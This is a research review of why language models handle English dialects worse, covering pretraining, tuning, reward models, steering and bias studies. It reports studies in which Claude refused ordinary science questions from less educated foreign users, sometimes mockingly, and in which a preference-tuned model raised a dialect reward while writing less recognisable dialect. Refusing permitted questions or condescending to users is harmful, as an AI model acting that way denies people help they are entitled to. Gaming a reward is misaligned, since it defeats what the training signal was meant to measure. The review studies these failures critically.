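(r(x, y₁) − b) − (r(x, y₂) − b) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so the penalty cancels out. Yang scored only one response per question, and a change in that score doesn't show whether the ranking of good and bad responses changed. Accuracy at choosing the better response does show this, which makes the older study the more relevant one for what a chatbot would learn.

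A reward model can also inherit a bias from the language model it is built on, rather than from its preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preferences but started from different language models. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The difference shrank with training, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. With models built on Qwen, a difference remained even then. Christian and colleagues studied values rather than dialect, but a reward model could inherit trouble with dialect in the same way.

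### What a gap in base models means for tuning mismatch

Yang concludes that every stage adds to the dialect gap, but the measurements show only that differences are present at every stage. Reward models and chatbots both start from a pretrained model, so a single weakness acquired in pretraining could show up in all the later measurements. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't identify when the disparities arise.

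Instruction and preference tuning cannot have caused a difference that existed before they began, so the higher loss in all nine base models is evidence against tuning mismatch as the only source of trouble with dialect. The main reservation is that developers now often include some instruction data in the last part of base training, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, so a base model may not be entirely untuned.

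However, the loss measures how well a model predicts a question, not how well it answers. Yang reports the accuracy gap only for instruction-tuned models, so these results don't show whether or how tuning changed it. A higher loss also doesn't always mean many more wrong answers, as the ReDial questions with deleted characters showed.

Tuning can also correct a weakness that comes from pretraining. RoBERTa recovered most of its losses on African American English after fine-tuning on dialect questions, with no change to its pretraining. A chatbot's dialect gap could therefore start with thin pretraining coverage and persist because the tuning data didn't correct it.

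Tuning can sometimes help a model handle unfamiliar text even when the tuning data contain nothing like it. Zheng and colleagues found that base models given prompts letter by letter often produced garbled replies, with spellings such as "haviin", apparently because they treated the prompts as full of mistakes and imitated them. After instruction tuning on normally tokenized text, the models replied fluently. The researchers traced the improvement largely to training that separates the user's message from the reply, so that the model no longer continues in the message's style. The same training might make a chatbot less sensitive to the style of a dialect prompt, but it would not teach the model what an unfamiliar grammatical form means.

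## Retraining models on more varied language

Changing one stage of training and seeing whether the dialect gap changes too is more informative than measuring existing models, as Yang did. Such experiments have usually raised dialect scores, often even without using any text in the dialect being tested. They also suggest that a model can learn to understand a dialect without learning to write in it.

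### Eighteen varieties of English

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) retrained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They first resumed the models' pretraining (*continued pretraining*) on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. The text covered 18 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Singapore English. They then instruction-tuned the models on an ordinary collection of prompts and answers, with no dialect added. Finally, they tried three methods of preference tuning, all set up to favour answers with dialect features.

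The table shows average scores on GLUE and on VALUE, its African American English version. African American English was not one of the 18 varieties, so any improvement on VALUE had to carry over from other varieties. The last column gives the range across the three preference-tuning methods.

| Model | Measure | At the start | After continued pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning |
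|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 to 64.3 |
| | VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8 to 66.2 |
| | Gap | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 | −2.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 48.9 to 49.5 |
| | VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 42.8 to 44.1 |
| | Gap | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 to 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 to 52.6 |
| | VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 43.4 to 45.5 |
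| | Gap | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 to 7.7 |

Qwen's gap disappeared, mostly because its dialect score rose by 9.5 points between the start and the end of instruction tuning. Llama's dialect score rose by only 0.6 points over the same stages while its standard score fell by 3.6, so its gap narrowed mostly because it got worse at standard English. Gemma got worse at both dialect and standard English.

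Continued pretraining alone lowered all six scores, and the gaps narrowed only because the standard scores fell further than the dialect ones. This seems to be evidence against the idea that more varied pretraining text would fix the problem, but the training method may have caused the drop. Painter and colleagues report 64,000 training steps with 512 sequences each, or nearly 33 million sequences, from a corpus of under 20 million tokens. Even if each sequence was only 100 tokens long, training would have gone through the corpus about 165 times. That much repetition could easily damage a model's other abilities. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) used a gentler method on Québec French, training only a small set of added parameters. According to Painter and colleagues, this narrowed the dialect gap with limited damage to other abilities.

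The corpus is also mostly formal or semi-formal, so it is a poor source of everyday dialect. It does cover British, Indian and Australian English, but on tests of sentiment and sarcasm in those varieties, only Qwen clearly gained from continued pretraining. Its sentiment score rose from 86.1 to 89.9 and its sarcasm score from 37.5 to 42.8. Gemma's sarcasm score fell from 34.4 to 12.5.

### Do the two averages cover the same tasks?

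Subtracting the VALUE average from the GLUE average gives a dialect gap only if both cover the same tasks, scored the same way. Painter and colleagues don't list the tasks in either average. *GLUE* (2018) has nine tasks, but Ziems and colleagues left one, a paraphrase test, out of VALUE because its text is proprietary.

Even if the GLUE average includes the paraphrase test, that can't explain the 12.3-point gap that Qwen started with, because a perfect score on one task out of nine would have raised its average by only about 4 points. But it could explain the negative gap. If Qwen scored 50% on the paraphrase test after instruction tuning, its average on the other eight tasks would be about 65.8, almost the same as its VALUE score of 65.6.

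Another task, CoLA, could matter more. It tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is acceptable English, and GLUE scores it by the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. If 70% of the sentences are acceptable, a model that calls every sentence acceptable has an accuracy of 70% but a correlation of 0. For that model, two averages over nine tasks would differ by almost 8 points if one used accuracy for CoLA and the other used the correlation. CoLA is also a strange test to rewrite in dialect. "We better than before" is grammatical in African American English, but a model that applies the rules of standard English will reject it even if it understands the sentence.

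The size of each gap is therefore doubtful, but the changes between stages are more reliable if Painter and colleagues used the same tests throughout. Even so, Llama's and Gemma's scores leave little room for a gap. Random guessing would average roughly 40% if CoLA is scored as a correlation, and no Llama VALUE score in the table is above 44.1.

### Why ordinary tuning is awkward for tuning mismatch

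Ordinary instruction tuning narrowed the gap between standard English and dialect scores in all three models, by 10.4 points in Qwen, 2.3 in Llama and 1.2 in Gemma. If tuning on standard English makes a model worse at dialect, the gap should have widened. Both scores rose at this stage, and the dialect score rose more each time, so a drop in standard English does not explain the narrower gap.

One possible reason is that instruction-tuned models answer an unusual prompt instead of continuing in its style, as Zheng and colleagues found with prompts split into single letters. The experiment can't settle this, because no model went through the same instruction tuning without continued pretraining first. Qwen may have learned something from the varied English that it could use only after tuning. Gemma is also evidence against a general benefit from instruction tuning, because Google had already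 instruction-tuned the version that Painter and colleagues started with, and it still had a 10-point gap. They also report a single random seed for all their training, so their results don't show how much the gaps would vary between runs.

They also tuned versions on dialect, using the *Multi-VALUE* rules to rewrite the tuning answers in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Qwen's gap on African American English was then 5.7, 9.8 or 5.2 points, depending on the variety, compared with −1.6 after ordinary tuning. The results for Llama and Gemma were mixed. Only the answers were in dialect. The prompts stayed in standard English, so the tuning data were no closer to what a dialect speaker would type, and the results are not strong evidence against tuning mismatch.

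*Harnessing Test-time Domain Adaptation for NLU tasks Involving Dialects of English* (2025) found, with dialect versions of GLUE, that fine-tuning on standard English in many cases gave higher scores than fine-tuning on dialect data. Dialect examples evidently don't help in every setting, although they helped RoBERTa in *VALUE* and *Multi-VALUE*.

### Pretraining on misspelt text

In *VALUE*, the researchers changed the tuning data and kept the pretrained model fixed. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an older and mainly English model, on web text in standard German, Italian and Arabic. They then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations, using labelled examples in the standard variety only. They tested it on dialects such as Bavarian, Neapolitan and Moroccan Arabic.

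In one task, the classifier labels spoken commands by what the speaker wants done. It first labelled a South Tyrolean request to set an alarm for ten in the morning as a restaurant booking. After extra pretraining on misspelt German, it labelled the request correctly.

Srivastava and Chiang compared five kinds of training text on nine combinations of language and task, and 43 of the 45 dialect scores beat the original model's. None of the training text was deliberately in dialect. But nine of the 45 scores came from training on unaltered text, which was meant as a control. The table gives the average dialect score over the nine combinations and the score for German commands.

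| Text for continued pretraining | Average dialect score | German commands, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 61.1 |
| Unaltered | 51.4 | 65.4 |
| Random spelling errors | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Spelling changes that imitate sound changes | 51.3 | 67.4 |
| Words split into unusual tokens | 50.8 | 63.3 |
| Some tokens replaced at random | 51.4 | 64.1 |

Most of the average gain came from training on more text in the standard language. Adding random spelling errors was the only alteration that clearly beat leaving the text unaltered, by 1.5 points on average, and nearly all of that advantage was in German. In the study's data, the German dialects differ from the standard largely in spelling, while the Arabic dialects differ more in vocabulary and grammar.

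A smaller check with Qwen2, which was trained on much more multilingual text than Llama 2, helps separate the effect of spelling errors from that of extra text. Training on unaltered standard text lowered Qwen2's dialect scores in four of six tests, while training on text with random spelling errors raised them in four. For German commands, the dialect score rose from 61.9 to 70.3 with spelling errors and to only 63.5 with unaltered text. Extra standard text may have helped Llama 2 mainly because its original training included little German, Italian or Arabic.

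This is good evidence that pretraining affects how well a classifier handles dialect, because the labelled data never changed. It also supports the broader idea that when pretraining covers a language thinly, the model handles its dialects worse too. However, the gap remained large. On German commands, it shrank from 33.1 points to 24.3 with spelling errors. The study didn't test whether a chatbot would answer dialect questions better.

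### Why spelling errors might work differently from token changes

Srivastava and Chiang argue that spelling changes and token changes help in different ways. In their South Tyrolean example, the German word "heute" (today) appears as "heinte". A random spelling change might turn "heute" into "helte". To predict the rest of the sentence, the model has to treat "helte" much as it treats "heute", and this may carry over to "heinte". If dialect words end up with activations close to those of their standard equivalents, a classifier trained on standard text will work on both.

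Splitting "heute" into "he" and "ute" changes the tokens but not the spelling. Replacing a token at random removes part of the sentence without adding another way to write it. Neither method trains the model on variant spellings, so any benefit would have to come from the model learning the language better in general.

To test this, they measured how similar the model's activations were for the two texts in a parallel pair, and how well the model predicted ordinary text. In German, cosine similarity rose from 0.78 in the original model to 0.85 after retraining on unaltered text and 0.90 after retraining on text with random spelling errors. With spelling errors, the gain in a dialect's score correlated at 0.81 with the rise in similarity and at 0.01 with better prediction. For unaltered text and the two token methods, gains correlated at about 0.4 with better prediction and only weakly with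 similarity.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The similarity correlations cover only varieties with parallel text, and the reported significance levels are consistent with 11 of them: three German, one Italian and seven Arabic. Similarity in Arabic was already 0.99 and could hardly rise, and most of the Arabic gains were smaller than the German ones. A difference between German and Arabic could therefore produce most of the 0.81 correlation. The token methods also improved prediction of dialect text only in Arabic, while prediction in German and Italian stayed the same or got slightly worse. The explanation for spelling errors is plausible, but the one for token changes has little direct support.

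### Japanese dialects in speech

Training on real dialect is the more obvious remedy. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, tried it with models that translate spoken Japanese into English. They chose translation because a chatbot can reply sensibly without understanding what was said. If someone mentions eating a dish with an unfamiliar dialect name, a chatbot can reply "Was it good?", but translating the sentence correctly requires identifying the dish.

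The researchers measured robustness by dividing the translation score for dialect by the score for standard Japanese. With Llama 3.1, this ratio was 0.84 for written input and 0.70 for speech on one set of sentences. They then added about 2,500 dialect recordings to roughly three million standard ones for training, and the ratio rose for most of the 20 dialects. The test recordings contained different sentences from the training recordings.

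A ratio can also rise because the standard score falls. Llama's speech scores were 0.206 for dialect and 0.295 for standard Japanese. If the standard score dropped by 0.02, the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.75 even if the model understood dialect no better. Mizumoto and colleagues note this risk and found that standard scores moved by up to about 0.02 in either direction. On average they rose slightly, so falling standard scores don't explain the general improvement.

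Something other than dialect might explain the improvement, though. The standard test sentences used a synthetic voice, while people recorded the dialect ones, so training on the dialect recordings could have made the model better at handling that collection's voices and microphones. The researchers also kept the language model frozen and trained only the part that connects it to the speech encoder, which turns sound into numbers. The improvement therefore concerns how the model processes the sound of dialect more than how it handles dialect words. Training the speech encoder as well helped further, but that version also trained for twice as many steps.

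### Recognising a dialect

In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) aimed to make models recognise dialects and choose suitable replies. They wrote conversations in nine national varieties of English, such as Irish and Philippine English, and made three versions of each. The first version changes only vocabulary and spelling. The second adds the grammar people in the country use, and the third adds only the grammar that linguists or native speakers considered suitable for a chatbot.

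They tuned Qwen3-8B on one version at a time and tested it on all three. The table averages the results.

| Tuning data | Naming the dialect | Choosing the reply in the right dialect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| A different version | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| The same version | 87.9% | 89.6% |

Tuning on a different version from the one tested gave most of the benefit, but scores were still 21 points lower for naming the dialect and 12 points lower for choosing the reply than when the versions matched. This mismatch was mild, since all three versions come from the same conversations and the same rewriting process. Some of the shared gain must also come from learning how the quiz works. Tuning on the users' grammar carried over best, perhaps because it contains the widest range of features.

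The skill also carried over to real text, though less well. On conversations and letters from the International Corpus of English, accuracy at naming the dialect rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. Accuracy fell only for Irish English, because the tuned model often took the word "wee" as a sign of Scottish English. Many features occur in several varieties, so some of these errors are reasonable guesses.

Naming a dialect and choosing a reply in it are partly separate skills. Tuning Qwen to choose replies made it better at naming dialects, by 16 to 20 points on the shortest conversations, but tuning it to name dialects lowered its accuracy at choosing replies by 10.6 points on average. Neither test measures whether a model gives dialect speakers correct answers, and a model could fully understand a message without knowing which country it came from.

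### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

The scores on VALUE, the German commands and the Japanese translations all measure understanding, because the dialect is in the input and the answer is a label or a translation. Painter and colleagues tested writing in dialect separately. If an Indian customer asks a company to "prepone" a delivery (bring it forward), a chatbot needs to know the word to help but can reply without using it.

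Continued pretraining on 18 varieties had almost no effect on how the models wrote. The researchers searched the answers for markers of Indian English, such as "I am understanding", and found almost none before or after ordinary instruction tuning. These markers became much more common only when the models were tuned on answers written in dialect. Speakers of each variety compared answers from the dialect-tuned Llama with answers from the ordinary version. Leaving out ties, they judged the dialect-tuned answers more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Each variety had just two judges, who often disagreed.

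For two of the preference-tuning methods, the researchers rewarded dialect features directly. A classifier estimated the probability pᵢ that an answer contained each feature i, and the dialect part of the reward was

log(1 + Σ pᵢ).

The formula adds up probabilities, so forty features at 10% each count as much as four that are certain. After continued pretraining, Qwen's answers already scored 2.83, equivalent to about 16 features per answer (e^2.83 − 1), although the separate search found almost no Indian English markers at that stage. Of the methods compared, GRPO raised this reward most, but it reduced the recognisable markers in Qwen's answers from 2.34 to 0.87 per thousand tokens. A model can evidently earn this reward without writing anything a speaker would recognise as dialect.

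It is also unclear how much dialect a chatbot should write. Annotators working with Oh and colleagues decided that models should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features listed in a standard atlas of English dialects, depending on the variety. Other native speakers preferred replies with the restricted grammar in about 81% of comparisons and replies with the users' grammar in 4%. Data for teaching a chatbot to understand a dialect should therefore cover far more of the dialect's grammar than the chatbot uses in its replies.

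## When a chatbot understands a dialect but treats its writer differently

A dialect gap can also arise when a chatbot understands the writer but treats them differently. For example, if two people ask how to dispute a medical bill, one in standard English and the other in African American English, a chatbot that understands both questions might explain the appeals process to the first person and just tell the second to call the hospital. Several studies have found that language models associate dialects with kinds of people, but fewer have shown that these associations, rather than misreading, make answers worse.

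### Judging a writer from a tweet

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. Instead of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard English.

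They put each tweet t into a prompt v(t), such as "a person who says t tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For n pairs, with t_a the dialect version and t_s the standard one, the association between an adjective x and the dialect is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | v(t_a)) / P(x | v(t_s))].

If "lazy" were twice as probable after the dialect version of every tweet, q would be log 2, or 0.69. The prompt does not mention race.

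The twelve models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all are now obsolete. GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The same method can compare occupations or verdicts. The occupations least associated with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, and the most associated included cook, soldier and guard. An occupation's association with the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in its prestige. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of dialect tweets and 62.1% of standard ones. When the prompt said the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence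 for 27.7% of dialect tweets and 22.8% of standard ones.

These figures combine the paired tweets with a second collection, in which the dialect and standard tweets were unrelated. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports the results separately. The difference in death sentences was 3.0 points for the pairs and 8.5 for the unrelated tweets, so much of the difference may have come from what people wrote about rather than from dialect. For convictions, the difference was larger for the pairs, at 8.5 points compared with 2.7 for the unrelated tweets.

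A tweet is not evidence of guilt, so any consistent difference in the models' decisions between paired tweets is an error. But the models had to choose between two outcomes, and a chatbot that could write freely might refuse to judge, so the rates are better evidence of what models associate with the dialect than of what a deployed system would decide.

### Prejudice or unfamiliar text?

A model that misreads a dialect tweet might also associate its author with negative traits because the tweet seems confused. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by randomly changing about a quarter of the words in standard tweets. This resembles the matched-noise control used with ReDial, except that the noisy tweets were much less predictable than the dialect ones. The researchers also compared the dialect with two others, using stories rewritten according to grammatical rules. The table shows how much more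 strongly GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated stereotypes of African Americans recorded in 1933 with the altered text than with the standard text.

| Source text | Alteration | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | African American English | 0.097 |
| Tweets | Random noise | 0.048 |
| Stories | African American English | 0.029 |
| Stories | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories | Indian English | 0.006 |
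| Short phrases | "she be drinking" | 0.111 |
| Short phrases | "he am going" | −0.005 |

GPT-2's perplexity averaged 882 on the noisy tweets and 339 on the dialect tweets, but the noisy tweets produced weaker stereotypes in all three types of model. They should have produced stronger ones if the stereotypes came from difficulty with the text. "He am going", an error that is not a feature of the dialect, produced no stereotypes. This is good evidence that difficulty with the text is not the main cause.

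The noisy tweets still produced half as strong an effect. Hofmann and colleagues point out that random changes sometimes imitate the dialect, for example by deleting "is". Even so, some of the effect could be a reaction to careless-looking text, whoever wrote it.

The comparison between dialects is less convincing. RoBERTa's score for Indian English was 0.046, close to its 0.053 for African American English, and T5 showed no clear effect for any of the three dialects. The adjectives also came from stereotypes of African Americans, so the test would miss a different prejudice against Indian speakers.

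Larger models predicted African American English text better than smaller ones did, but they associated the dialect more strongly with the stereotypes. A lack of African American English in the pretraining data can't easily explain this, because any prejudice that comes from poor understanding should shrink as models learn the dialect better. A model that has learned more of a dialect may also have learned more of what people say about its speakers.

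Asking the models to restate each tweet would be a useful further control. Speakers of the dialect could check the restatements, and the researchers could then calculate the associations using only the tweets that the model understood.

### Human feedback and newer models

Developers had hoped that preference tuning would remove such prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5. People had rated each adjective from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rating of the top five adjectives for them rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For writers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

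A likely reason is that the feedback data contained comparisons about race but none that taught the model to treat the two dialects alike. This would be a tuning mismatch that affects how the model treats people rather than what it understands. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

Newer models still show the pattern. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The paper reports the difference between versions as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across pairs. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they scored the standard versions higher for articulation, with d between 0.59 and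 0.69, while the difference for determination was negligible.

Showing both versions together made most differences larger. DeepSeek-V3's values of d rose by 52% on average. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, but the two tweets differ only in style, so the comparison also prompts the model to look for a difference in style.

The models were also rating the tweets, not the people who wrote them. The largest differences were in articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which can all describe a piece of writing. A low score for sophistication might mean only that the tweet is informal, but lower scores for intelligence are harder to explain that way. Having the models rate casual tweets in standard English too would help separate a reaction to informality from a reaction to dialect.

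Kondapally and colleagues then tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. This reduced the differences for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it rated them side by side, the differences grew for eight of the twelve traits. Tuning on dialect pairs can evidently reduce unequal treatment in one format without reducing it in another.

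The problem extends beyond English and race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar bias. According to Kondapally and colleagues, the models attached more negative traits to some German dialects than to standard German. Most comparisons of standard and African American English can't show whether a model is reacting to the writer's apparent race or to the dialect's low prestige.

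Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada designed a study to separate how well a model understands a dialect from how it treats the writer. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, November 2026) describes how Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models assessed the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, producing over half a million scores for adjectives such as "trustworthy" and "shady". The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

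Adding the Nigerian varieties usefully separates race from prestige. A model might infer that writers of both are Black, but only one is a standard variety. If race alone mattered, both should score equally badly, whereas if prestige mattered, Pidgin should score worse. Orji says that because the meanings match, any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". That is true, but a dialect can affect a score because the model misreads it as well as because the model is prejudiced against it. Nigerian Pidgin differs far more from standard English than the other varieties do, so the models may have understood it less well. A comprehension test on the same sentences would show whether they had.

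Models that process speech can also react to accent. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Accent bias* on a University of Washington study in which all speakers read the same script, and Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers.

### How speakers rated ChatGPT's replies

In these experiments, a model judges someone, but most people use a chatbot to get a reply. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English (*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, 2024). Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales.

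Replies to the other eight varieties scored 25% worse than replies to standard American and British English for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. However, replies to African American English were no worse for stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. Speakers of the eight varieties rated the replies as about 10% more respectful, perhaps because they associate standard English with respect.

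A test for different treatment needs to rate comprehension separately from condescension. The percentages for GPT-3.5 can't show which problem was larger, because they are relative changes on a scale that starts at 1. If replies to standard English averaged 1.6 for demeaning content and 4.0 for comprehension, a change of 0.4 points would be 25% of the first and only 10% of the second. So although the comprehension gap is the smallest of the four, we can't conclude that GPT-3.5 mostly understood the messages and was rude anyway.

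The messages also differed in more than dialect. The American and British ones came from Reddit, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and several other sets were personal letters. Different people rated each variety, and they may have used the scales differently. Using the same messages written in each variety would remove the first problem. To separate condescension from misunderstanding, the researchers could compare only the replies that raters judged to show full understanding of the message.

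A second test, in which the models had to imitate the writer's style, gives stronger evidence that a model can understand a message better and still reply in a way that its writer finds worse. Across all varieties, raters scored GPT-4's imitations 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. Stereotyping increased more for the standard varieties (39%) than for the less prestigious ones (14%), so imitation itself seems to have caused the problem.

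*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that the shopping assistant Rufus also gave lower-quality replies to messages in several less prestigious English dialects, and that typing errors made the problem worse. Rufus may have had trouble reading messages with errors, or it may have taken them less seriously because they looked careless.

### Correcting the dialect, and steering a model away from it

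Chatbots usually reply to dialect in standard English. In Fleisig and colleagues' first test, GPT-3.5's replies contained 3% as many distinctive features of African American English as the messages did, compared with 78% for standard American English. A model can reply this way even when it recognises the dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on transcripts of interviews with speakers of the dialect. With reasoning turned on, the model identified five of the dialect's grammatical features with an F1 score of 0.91, well above the other models tested. But when asked to continue the conversations, it used the least dialect of the three models.

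*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examined this preference for standard English in six open models. Given the first half of a dialect tweet, all six assigned a higher probability to a standard ending than to a dialect one. The preference was strongest for negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Results were more mixed when the models had to pick the better ending. Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the dialect ending 63.4% of the time.

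Some of the differences in how the models labeled the mood of dialect and standard tweets were ordinary inconsistency. The study's figures imply that Gemma gave the same label to a dialect tweet and its back-translation about 97% of the time, but to the dialect and standard versions only 85% of the time, so dialect clearly affected its labels. For Llama 3.1, the rates were roughly 53% and 47%, so most of the differences in its labels would have occurred without any change of dialect.

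The researchers then changed the models' behaviour without retraining them, by a method called activation steering. The hidden state h of a layer is the list of numbers it passes to the next layer. For thousands of pairs, they subtracted the hidden state for the standard text from the one for the dialect text, then averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction v for each layer. While the model was running, they replaced h with

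h + βwv,

where β sets the overall strength and w is the layer's weight. They steered four layers, chosen because activity there most strongly moved the model towards dialect endings. Yang's probes had shown that hidden states contain information about the wording of a question, but steering tests whether changing that information changes what the model does.

Steering raised Phi-4's choice of dialect endings after dialect text from 39.3% to 58.3%, and raised agreement between its mood labels for the two versions from 74% to 86%. Across the six models, agreement rose by 4 to 14 points. In a blind comparison, three native speakers on the research team judged the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points.

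Steering doesn't teach a model new words or grammar, so the models must already have had some knowledge that they weren't using. This is evidence that thin coverage doesn't fully explain their preference for standard endings. It doesn't show prejudice against the writer, since a model may just continue in standard English because it is far more common in training data.

The improvement in mood labels is harder to interpret, because two labels can agree and both be wrong. The obvious next experiment is to steer a model while it answers dialect questions with known answers, such as those in ReDial. If the model's scores rose, it must have been able to understand more of the questions than its original answers suggested.

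### The same question from different people

A study can rule out misreading by keeping the question the same and changing only what the model is told about the person asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) did this with multiple-choice questions in standard English, each preceded by a short self-description. In one experiment, the descriptions differed in nationality and education but had similar wording and the same hobbies. The table shows the percentage of science questions that three older models answered correctly.

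| Description | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude scored 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one on identical questions, though it could answer most of them. GPT-4's scores hardly changed, although they fell two to three points with another set of less educated descriptions. Llama's losses are less informative because it also lost 21 points for the more educated American. Any irrelevant text before the question seems to have lowered its score.

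Claude lost some points because it refused to answer. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions with no user description. When a man from a Russian village asked a science question whose answer was "nuclear", Claude said it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives. Of its refusals to less educated users, 43.7% contained condescending or mocking language.

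However, several of the published replies look more like role-play than contempt. Claude answered a question about investing with "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", and in another reply it said that its schooling had focused on practical things. The prompt placed the description directly before the question, and Claude apparently took it as a character to play. A model playing someone with little schooling will naturally get science questions wrong. Poole-Dayan and colleagues could test this by labelling the description as information about the user and telling the model to answer as itself.

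The results also don't transfer directly to dialect. In one experiment, the less educated American writes "I ain't got much book learnin'". Claude refused less educated Americans 3.0% of the time, slightly less often than when it had no description of the user. Refusals rose for people who were both foreign and less educated, so non-standard English alone doesn't seem to have caused the increase.

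In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested stated identity and dialect separately on two newer open models. They found that refusals became more common when users said they were Black but almost disappeared when the request was in dialect. How a model treats people who state their identity is therefore a poor guide to how it treats people whose writing suggests it. A fuller study would combine each stated identity with each dialect to show whether one changes the effect of the other.

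### When should a chatbot adapt?

Treating writers differently is sometimes appropriate. A good teacher explains fractions differently to a child and to an accountant, and someone who writes in hesitant English may be glad of short sentences. Simpler explanations for questions written in dialect, like those that Zhou and colleagues found, might therefore help some writers.

A dialect is weak evidence of what its writer wants. It doesn't reliably show how much schooling they have had, for example, since a professor can write in African American English. Speakers also disagree about whether chatbots should imitate their dialect. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, one Nigerian participant was glad that ChatGPT responded "like people like me", while a speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing it. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in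 which African American users felt alienated both by writing tools that failed to recognise their dialect and by tools that tried to imitate it. Letting people choose how a chatbot writes to them is therefore safer than guessing from their grammar.

A patient who describes chest pain in casual language may welcome a casual reply, but the advice on whether to go to hospital should be the same as for anyone else with those symptoms. The facts in an answer and decisions to refuse should also stay the same. Simplifying an answer can change its substance as well as its style, because a shorter answer may leave out a warning or a deadline. Researchers can check for this by listing the points that a good answer needs and counting how many appear in each version, whatever its tone.

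The case for adaptation doesn't apply to the trials and job decisions in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, where the model was judging the writer for someone else. An employer may reasonably care how well an applicant writes formal English if the job requires it, but a casual tweet is poor evidence of that and no evidence of whether someone committed a crime.

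## A test that could separate the explanations

Most experiments so far change only one or two things, such as the tuning data, the wording of a question or the description of the person asking. A result that fits tuning mismatch therefore often fits thin pretraining coverage too, and an altered task could also explain part of it. Five comparisons on the same parallel pairs would separate the four explanations much better, though some require training new models.

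### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Tuning mismatch | Thin pretraining coverage | Different treatment of the writer | Altered task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, then the same model tuned on standard text | Tuning widens the gap | The gap exists before tuning | No firm prediction | Similar gap in both |
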